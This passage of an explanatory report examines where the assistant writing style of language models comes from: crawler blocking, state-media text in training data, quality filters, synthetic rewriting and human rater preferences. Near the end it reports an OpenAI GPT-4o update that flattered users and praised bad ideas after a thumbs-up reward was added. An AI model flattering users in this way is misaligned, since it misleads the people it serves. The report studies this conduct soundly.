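Bloomberg's team notes that filings differ greatly from the usual training documents, whereas press releases resemble news stories in content and style. This resemblance makes the influence of press releases hard to isolate, because a model could have learned the same phrasing from journalism, some of which copies press releases. The team tested the model on financial tasks and general benchmarks, which do not measure whether it writes like a press office. To find that out, they would have needed a second model trained without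 the "Press" category.

### Does crawler blocking favour corporate pages?

Since 2023, many publishers have used robots.txt to ask AI crawlers not to visit their sites. This file lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, but when researchers tested the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl in 2025, the crawlers complied. If journalists and forum users withdraw their writing while companies leave theirs open, the corporate share of new crawls should rise.

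Some types of website block AI crawlers more often than others. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. The figure was 4.0% for shopping sites. In a separate set of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% fully blocked GPTBot, as did 55.4% of the outlets that a media-rating site scored high on factual reporting.

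Young companies are even less likely to block AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, which describes such sites as mostly marketing and documentation. Only 11 of the startups (1.9%) blocked GPTBot, even though blocking it from any one of six common pages was enough to count. Just 3.2% blocked any training crawler. The sample covers software and finance companies from a single startup investor's directory, so the figures do not describe companies in general. The researchers also run a business that measures companies' visibility in AI answers.

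If blocking removed a third of news articles, 4% of product pages and 10% of everything else from WebOrganizer's unfiltered corpus, news articles would fall from 9.0% of the corpus to 6.8%, while product pages would rise only from 11.5% to 12.5%. In this rough calculation, blocking reduces journalism's share much more than it increases the share of corporate writing. The true effect could be larger, because popular sites block more often (a quarter of the top thousand block GPTBot) and may hold more text than average.

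Evidence from actual corpora is indirect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, an open English corpus made from Common Crawl. Outlets with high factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025, but the comparison cannot show that blocking caused the fall. A sample from a 2025 crawl had a similar mix of site categories to the popular web, but less adult content. Those categories describe the subject of a whole site, so they can't distinguish a company's press releases from customer reviews on the same site.

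There appears to be no measurement of how the share of corporate pages has changed since news sites and forums began blocking crawlers. Running WebOrganizer's classifier on one crawl from each year would measure this directly.

Even a measured trend in new crawls would not carry over directly to models. Developers reuse old snapshots, and more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in the FineWeb-Edu corpus came from sites that now block Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. Commercial developers can also buy access. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others, so a commercial corpus may contain journalism that an open one lacks.

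### State media as a test of influence

To show that corporate text influences a model's style, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the output changes. Its presence in a corpus is not enough, because a press release in the training data may affect little beyond a base model's ability to write press releases. The base Llama 3 models in Reinhart and colleagues' study were trained on a large amount of web text, yet they were closer to human style than the post-trained versions.

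The best worked example concerns political content rather than style. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. In the CulturaX corpus, 3.1 million documents overlapped with this material. That was 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that overlapped ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. An institution with a small share of a corpus can therefore supply much of the text on the subjects it cares about. The same may be true of a company and its products, though the study did not test this.

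Outsiders cannot inspect the corpora of commercial models, so the researchers looked for memorised text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each, and checked how closely their continuations matched the real endings. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. So the material, or close copies of it, was very probably in their training data.

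The experiment on influence used an open model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining with up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and from the same period
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer of a version without the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. Because the unscripted news matched the scripted news in topic and date, the difference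 between them suggests that the answers were affected by how the state wanted events presented, not just by the events themselves.

One published example suggests that the training data may have affected wording. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no, saying that China's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy", a stock phrase of official prose. But the judge rated favourability rather than style, and a single answer cannot establish a change of style.

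The setup also differs from normal pretraining because the model saw the state material last, and recent text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The researchers therefore describe the result as a plausible mechanism, not a measurement of what happened to any commercial model. Their additional checks include a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1.

The researchers also looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no better than chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, four OpenAI and Anthropic models were more favourable to governments in the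 local language than in English where the press was less free. These comparisons cannot rule out other explanations, such as people generally writing more warmly about a country in its own language, and the researchers base their conclusion on all six studies together.

Waight and colleagues argue that any large institution, including a company, could influence models in this way. They expect the effect to be strongest when the institution produces a large amount of one kind of content, phrases key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. English corporate writing meets the first condition and arguably the second, since press releases and product pages reuse many stock phrases. It does not meet the third at all, because it competes with an enormous amount of other English text. The results for Chinese state media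 therefore probably overstate what corporate prose could do through pretraining alone.

Researchers could adapt the Llama experiment to test this. They could continue pretraining one copy of an open base model on press releases and another on news articles about the same events, fine-tune both in the same way, and count features such as nominalisations and "not X but Y" contrasts in each model's answers to ordinary questions.

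## How filtering and rewriting change the prose a model learns from

A quality filter is a classifier that developers use to choose which web pages to keep for pretraining. It scores each page by how closely it resembles pages that a person or a model has picked as good, and the resemblance can be in wording as much as in subject. The corporate formats that Wettig and colleagues identified lost at least half of their share of the corpus under two quality filters, although neither filter has a rule about press releases or product pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training on them, which changes the wording directly.

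### How a quality filter works

To build a filter, developers either collect texts they already trust, such as Wikipedia articles, or have a language model grade a sample of crawled web pages. They use these texts or grades to train a small classifier, run it on every page, and keep the pages that score above a cut-off. The classifier has to be small because it must score so many pages. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), scoring the 15 trillion tokens of the open FineWeb corpus took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, even with a model of about 110 million parameters.

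Take two invented pages about cleaning a kettle:

> My kettle was full of white crusty stuff, so I boiled vinegar in it, left it for an hour and rinsed it out.

> To remove limescale from a kettle, boil vinegar in it, leave it for an hour and rinse it thoroughly.

Both pages describe the same method. Suppose the developers used encyclopedia articles and manuals as their reference texts, and the classifier learned a weight for each word or pair of words, positive if it is more common in the reference texts than on the web at large. On the first page, "my" (−0.4), "I" (−0.5) and "stuff" (−0.6) add up to −1.5. On the second, "to remove" (+0.7) and "thoroughly" (+0.5) add up to 1.2. If the other words have zero weight, the sigmoid function gives scores of 0.18 and 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.6, only the second page enters the corpus. The classifier penalizes the first person because the reference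 texts rarely use it, even though the developers never decided to exclude it. With personal blogs as the reference texts, the result could easily have been the opposite.

### Grading pages for educational value

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passed a filter for educational value. Its developers had the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, using a prompt that awards points one at a time. A page can earn the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that is suitable for school use, perhaps like the introduction to a textbook. The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. The developers aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages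 such as research abstracts.

They then trained the small classifier to predict Llama's grades and kept every page whose predicted grade rounded to 3 or higher. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 used the same technique on their own non-public pretraining data.

The prompt makes style part of the grade, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) measured how much style affects the scores on 100,000 FineWeb pages. Another open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrote each page like a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas checked. Most pages stayed below the cut-off, but 6% or 7% (the paper gives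 both figures) went from rejected to accepted, which is a lot for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of the text. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.43 and 0.41 points.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting a muddled page can make it easier to learn from. But Llama-style grading also seems generous. When three people graded each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, since the researchers picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

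### Looking for text that resembles chatbot answers

DCLM-fasttext uses reference texts instead of grades. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built it for an open benchmark in which researchers compete to assemble the best training data. They tried several reference sets, kept the top-scoring 10% of pages each time, and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on the result:

| Reference set | Average score on 22 tasks |
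|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The winning set had 200,000 examples. Li and colleagues took 100,000 from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. For the rest they used r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and paired each question with its top-voted answer, or the longer one if two tied. They drew another 200,000 examples at random from ordinary web text to train the classifier on what to reject.

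A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes OpenHermes as a million entries of "primarily GPT-4 generated data". Wettig and colleagues describe the whole reference set as mostly GPT-4 conversations, but GPT-4 wrote no more than about half of the examples. Its share of the words could be higher or lower, depending on how long the Reddit answers are. In both halves, each example consists of a request followed by an explanation. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) contrasts this format with the encyclopedic and book-style prose that older filters used as a reference.

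The style of a post-trained model can therefore influence which text later models are trained on. The crawl behind DCLM ends in 2022 because Li and colleagues wanted to keep out text generated by language models, so the filter mostly selects pages by people who happened to write a little like GPT-4 or a popular Reddit explainer. The filter uses single words and pairs of words as features. These were usually enough for Sun and colleagues to tell chatbots apart, so the filter can in principle pick up a chatbot's phrasing.

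Wettig and colleagues estimated how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They drew pages at random in the same proportions as each filter's output, ignoring the filter's scores. This mix alone gave a small model 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, so most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit comes from choosing among pages of the same topic and format. The chosen pages may differ in style, but the researchers also suggest other differences, such as spelling mistakes and factual errors, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

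Other developers have since reused the filter. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another large pretraining corpus, combines it with a second classifier whose reference set includes synthetic text. A filter can also produce good benchmark results without chat-like reference texts. In *Gaperon* (2025), a report on open English and French models, a filter trained on a model's low, medium and high ratings of general quality did about as well as FineWeb-Edu.

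### Whose writing passes

The filter for GPT-3, a commercial model from 2020, selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing this filter favours. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They used 10,000 opinion pieces to separate the effects of style and subject. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9. Subject could matter much more. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

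Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest, with a doubling of local home values, for instance, associated with a one-point increase in score. But the effects add up in areas that have all these advantages.

The scores correlated poorly with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as articles from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. In a set of 12,100 English exam essays, the question that candidates answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The highest scores, by a wide margin, went to essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored among the lowest. This is consistent with the filter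 favoring impersonal prose, though the subject of advertising may also have raised scores.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used "about" pages to sort 10.3 million websites into those of individuals and organisations, then applied ten filters, four of which only check whether a page is in English. The filters generally favoured individuals. The researchers had expected them to favour organisations, which can pay for editors and so should benefit from a preference for impersonal, edited prose. One set of simple rules, originally written for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic.

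Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and used fewer common words such as "the" and "of". Many pages on shopping sites are mostly lists of products. The result fits the drop in product pages under the newer filters and counts against the idea that filtering fills corpora with corporate prose, though filters could still favour the organisations that do write at length. The choice of reference texts also affected which subjects passed the filters. Filters that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to research, film and music.

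Filters also make the English in a corpus less varied. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, also called African American English. Their automatic detector flagged 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language, particularly when the texts came from social media or song lyrics.

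The absolute figures are too high, because native speakers who checked flagged texts from C4 found features of the variety in fewer than half of them. Some of the texts that did resemble the variety came from companies' social media accounts. The detector's errors could differ between the two corpora, but only an enormous difference would explain a thirtyfold gap.

### Rewriting pages before pretraining

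A filter that rejects a chatty web page about kettles also discards the advice on it. Rewriting the page keeps the advice but changes the style. Developers prompt a post-trained model to rewrite web pages, then add its output to the pretraining data, usually alongside original pages.

The prompts cover a fairly small set of registers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used two prompts to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, one for clear, coherent and well-structured English like that of Wikipedia, and the other for a conversational series of questions and answers. A base model trained on the second kind of text learns from machine-written dialogue well before supervised fine-tuning. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared rewriting models, source texts and prompts, including prompts for structured teaching material. It used the best combination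 to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, more than a third the size of FineWeb-Edu.

One page can also yield several rewrites. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote Portuguese pages in four styles each, producing about 30 billion tokens of synthetic text from 10 billion tokens of original text. A model trained on both the original and synthetic text would learn from about three machine-written tokens for every original one.

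It is hard to say how much of a typical corpus now comes from rewriting. Li and colleagues note that even developers who release a model's weights often describe its training data only in broad terms, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for the leading commercial models. The share can be large in experiments, and *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic pretraining data, describes tests with equal amounts of rewritten and ordinary web text.

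*BeyondWeb* also reports that standard synthetic data helps at first and then yields diminishing returns because its style varies too little. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) similarly found that, in fine-tuning data, vocabulary grew much faster with sample size in human text than in synthetic text from any model tested. Variety of meaning differed only slightly (0.971 for human text and 0.951 for synthetic text). Rewritten web pages may keep more variety than this synthetic text, since each starts from a different human original.

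The choice of rewriting model made little difference to benchmark scores in *BeyondWeb*. Four models from different families produced gains of 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points, and the models with higher scores did not produce better training data. The choice could still matter a great deal for prose, because models have distinctive vocabularies and a multiple-choice benchmark would not show whether a model trained on the rewritten text had picked up its rewriter's vocabulary.

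### Does the base model write differently?

These studies show that filtering and rewriting change the registers in the training text. The claim that this change produces the assistant style is an inference, and most of the evidence concerns benchmark scores. *Register Always Matters* (2025) comes close to testing the claim by training small models on one web register at a time. It found that the choice of register substantially affected performance, but this result doesn't show how register affects the models' writing style.

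*The FineWeb Datasets* has more direct evidence because it uses perplexity to measure how well small models trained on each corpus predict different kinds of text. A model with a perplexity of 24 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
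|---|---|---|
| Research papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Filtering made academic prose easier to predict and informal writing harder. Perplexity on the white-aligned tweets nearly doubled, so much of the effect on tweets must come from their informality or subject matter. The effect was larger still for tweets in African American English. A language model uses the same predictions to write, so the model trained on FineWeb-Edu should also produce informal prose less often when the prompt doesn't call for it. However, the measurements cover broad registers, so they provide little evidence about specific habits such as bold labels, "delves" or needless contrasts.

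Filters that favor chat-like text also cannot be the origin of the assistant style. The DCLM reference set already included GPT-4's answers, so GPT-4 must have acquired its style in some other way. Such a filter could pass part of that style on to later models, but it doesn't appear to replace post-training. Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained on their filtered pages would gain less from later instruction tuning, and found that it still benefited.

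Meta filtered Llama 3's pretraining data with a classifier like the one used for FineWeb-Edu, yet the Llama 3 base models in Reinhart and colleagues' study stayed close to human grammar. Filtering for educational value was evidently not enough to give a base model the grammar of an assistant. But those models were continuing human prose, and base models tend to follow the style of the text they continue. A bias from filtering would be easier to see in text generated from a short, neutral opening. Researchers could compare such text from the small models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which are already public.

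## What human raters prefer when they compare texts

The assistant style may come from the workers whom developers pay to compare answers, since quality filters cannot be its origin. These workers may favour some words without noticing. Companies publish almost none of the preference data, so researchers study finished models and open datasets, or hire their own raters.

### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

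Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, ranked the words in 26.7 million PubMed abstracts by how much more common they had become between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept the top 50 that remained. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had, including "delve", "intricate", "realm" and "underscores".

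OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward checked some likely sources to see whether ChatGPT might simply have been reproducing it. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but no more than 3.2 times per million in research preprints, news, PubMed or Wikipedia. They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of the open Llama 2 model. ChatGPT's abstracts and the human ones were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. Post-training had evidently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, though this comparison cannot show how much of the shift came from RLHF rather than SFT, or from the 21 words rather than the rest of the abstracts.

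They asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT-3.5. One contained at least three of the 21 words and the other contained none. Across 607 usable ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and raters chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

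Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive. Some participants may already have associated "delve" with ChatGPT. Forcing the words into an abstract could also make it worse, as in one about spinal injuries that includes the odd claim "These findings surpass previous knowledge".

The favoured words also differ between models. In abstracts by GPT-4o-mini, a later commercial model, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Raters with fixed tastes would not produce these changes, but OpenAI could have changed its raters, its other training data, or both.

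### A preference of 52 to 48

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to continue. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base continuations and 51.4 times in the Instruct ones. For the verb "underscore," the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

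The new rater experiment did not force words into the text. The Instruct model wrote 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers, working from keywords. Juzek and Ward then scored each abstract by adding up a weight for every word in it:

weight of a word = percentage increase from Base to Instruct / 1,000

The researchers paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of similar length for the same paper, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favoured the higher-scoring abstract. If raters had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test.

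That test treats all the ratings as independent. In fact each person rated up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an average preference of 0.524, with z = 33.2, which they report as highly significant. But this z compares 0.524 with zero, and a preference of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. The comparison that matters is with an even split:

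standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

distance from an even split = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5 standard errors

The usual threshold is about 2. So these raters leaned towards the high-scoring abstracts in these 30 pairs, but the study is only weak evidence that the same would hold for other raters and abstracts.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants, most of them for failing attention checks hidden in the text. They note that this rate is in line with similar online studies. The remaining participants were presumably more careful readers. But Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, excluding inattentive people may have removed some of the effect they were looking for.

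The scores are also noisy. Fourteen of the words with the largest increases have a rate of 0.6 per million in the Base sample, which is about one occurrence. One more occurrence would roughly halve the word's increase, which serves as its weight in the score. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average total of 7.2 for the high-scoring abstracts. "Radar" adds 2.6 points, because the Instruct model happened to repeat it when continuing a few abstracts about radar.

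Raters do not seem to have liked the word "nuanced". They chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" did in their first study. They noticed this difference only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing any of their original 21 words, which are the best known, in case raters recognised them. They also list 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models and show that Instruct used 28 of them more than Base did. But those 32 include the 21 removed words, so the experiment did not test whether raters like "intricate" or "realm".

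Even a firm preference among raters for these words would not show how they got into Llama. Besides preference training, Instruct went through SFT, safety training and tool-use training that Base did not. Juzek and Ward treat preference training as the most plausible cause because nobody has shown that the other steps lead to overused words. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, which teaches wording directly. Counting "nuanced" in an OLMo model's output after SFT and again after DPO would help to separate the effects of the two steps.

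Boggia suggests that if preference training can make models overuse a word, it can also make them overuse a sentence pattern such as "not X but Y", but acknowledges that this is an inference.

### A preference for predictable text

Raters might also favour familiar writing in general, whatever words it contains. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tendency in preference data typicality bias, and model it as part of the reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

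r(x, y) = true quality + α × log p(y | x) + noise

Here p(y | x) is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, a proxy for how typical the answer is. Typicality has no effect when α is zero, but when α is positive, raters tend to prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of answers of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, an open dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two large open base models. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07.

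Suppose answer A has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and answer B has −1.5, so a typical token has a probability of about 37% in A and 22% in B. With α at 0.57, the chance that raters find A more helpful is sigmoid(0.57 × 0.5), or 57%. In HelpSteer, moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the predicted chance by 17 to 19 percentage points. This effect is considerably larger than the preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, but the HelpSteer answers were also much freer to differ from each other.

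Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four other datasets, using five smaller base models. Across the combinations of dataset and model, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only two of these datasets consist of human judgements. GPT-4 rated the third, and the fourth mixes sources, so the results from those two cannot show what people prefer. The four datasets also mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the more probable answer may sometimes have been preferred because it was right.

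Matching HelpSteer answers on correctness doesn't fully separate predictability from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or length, and a clear, well-organised answer could be both more predictable and more helpful. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) points out that preference pairs in general compare different responses, so they cannot isolate one feature. HelpSteer raters favour predictable answers, but α may partly measure quality that the correctness rating missed.

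If raters do favour conventional answers, more ratings will not remove that bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. In experiments on four open models, they found that SFT has no such built-in bias. With enough human survey answers or human-written programs, the variety of the models' output moved towards the human level, whether it had started too low or too high.

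Typicality bias, a preference for text to which a base model already assigns high probability, explains repetitive output better than it explains the use of the word "nuanced". It could explain why a chatbot tells the same coffee joke five times in a row, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, because many jokes are about equally good and the bias favours the most familiar one. But Llama's base model hardly ever used "nuanced", so the bias offers no obvious reason for a model trained from it to adopt the word.

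### Did "delve" come from raters' English?

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that an unsolicited email had contained the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT wrote it. Nigerians objected that the word is ordinary in their English. The writer Elnathan John, quoted by the news site Pulse Nigeria, complained that people forced to master a colonial language were now hearing that nobody uses "delve" in real life. That April the journalist Alex Hern wrote in the *Guardian* that companies such as OpenAI often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people have excellent English (summarised in Willison, 2024). If formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, he suggested, the raters may have passed it on to the models.

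Human workers could have made a model use "delve" more often in two ways. They could have used the word in example answers written for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which supply vocabulary directly. Workers who only compare answers could have made it more common by preferring answers that contain it, but they couldn't have introduced it, because the model has to produce the word before they can reward it.

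There is little evidence that the word is especially common in Nigerian English. In their first study, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable collections from different countries, and found no variety in which their 21 words were unusually frequent. But most of these collections hold only about a million words, so a word that occurs a few times per million would barely appear in them.

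Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the wider idea that raters pass on their English to models. Scale AI, which supplies rating work to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi generated text from the base and post-trained versions of both open models, counted pairs of adjacent words, and measured how far the counts were from those of Nigerian and US English. The results for the two base models were about the same. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. After post-training, Llama 2 also used fewer contractions such as "it's", which formal Nigerian English tends to avoid.

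This is the most direct evidence for regional influence, but it depends on an inference that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers for Llama 2. Meta also changed other parts of post-training between the two models. The comparison corpora differ in genre as well as country. The word pairs that marked the US corpus included "do you" and "i was", which suggests it contains more conversation or storytelling, so a model could appear to move towards the Nigerian corpus just by becoming more formal.

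For "delve" itself, the counts are tiny:

| Text | Word pairs containing "delve" | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12 |
| US English | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 49 |

Each use of "delve" normally appears in two word pairs, so the Nigerian figure represents perhaps three uses. The word appears to be about four times as common in the Nigerian corpus as in the US corpus, and its rate grew more in Llama 2 (eightfold) than in Llama 3.1 (sixfold). But the finished Llama 3.1, supposedly trained without Nigerian raters, used it more often than the finished Llama 2. Chooi draws no firm conclusion about "delve" from these numbers.

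Nigerian vocabulary also would not directly explain a model's word preferences in other languages, such as Korean or Polish, though the model might carry over a preference learned in English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Juzek later compared the commercial model GPT-4.1 with human news writing in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" in 24 of them.

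The evidence lacks a record of who rated which answers and a comparison between groups of raters. Juzek and Ward recruited only in the Global South, so their second experiment cannot show whether people elsewhere would have chosen differently. They also mention explanations unrelated to region. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so raters may have been slightly ahead of a general change in English. Alternatively, anyone comparing unfamiliar texts quickly may favor words that sound learned.

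### Votes from the public

Developers also learn from ordinary users, who are not paid to rate and choose their own questions. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry model of these votes, in which each language model has a single strength. In August 2024 the site's researchers Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced style control in a post called *Does Style Matter?*. They added the two answers' differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the model:

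P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of about 0.4 in log-odds. If A usually writes longer answers and the fitted effect of length accounts for 0.25 of that 0.4, about 0.15 remains, and we would expect A to win only 54% of votes between answers of equal length.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, the smaller commercial models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open Llama 3.1 405B rose. However, the method uses ordinary votes, where length and content vary together, so the correction may remove some quality along with the style. It also covers only length and formatting, so an answer full of "nuanced" and "underscore" would keep any advantage those words gave it.

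On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

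Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for flattery and released the update anyway. The company has not released a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from it. The case shows that people can approve of individual answers and still dislike the habit that results, though it concerns tone and offers no evidence about particular words.

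### Ratings without a settled preference

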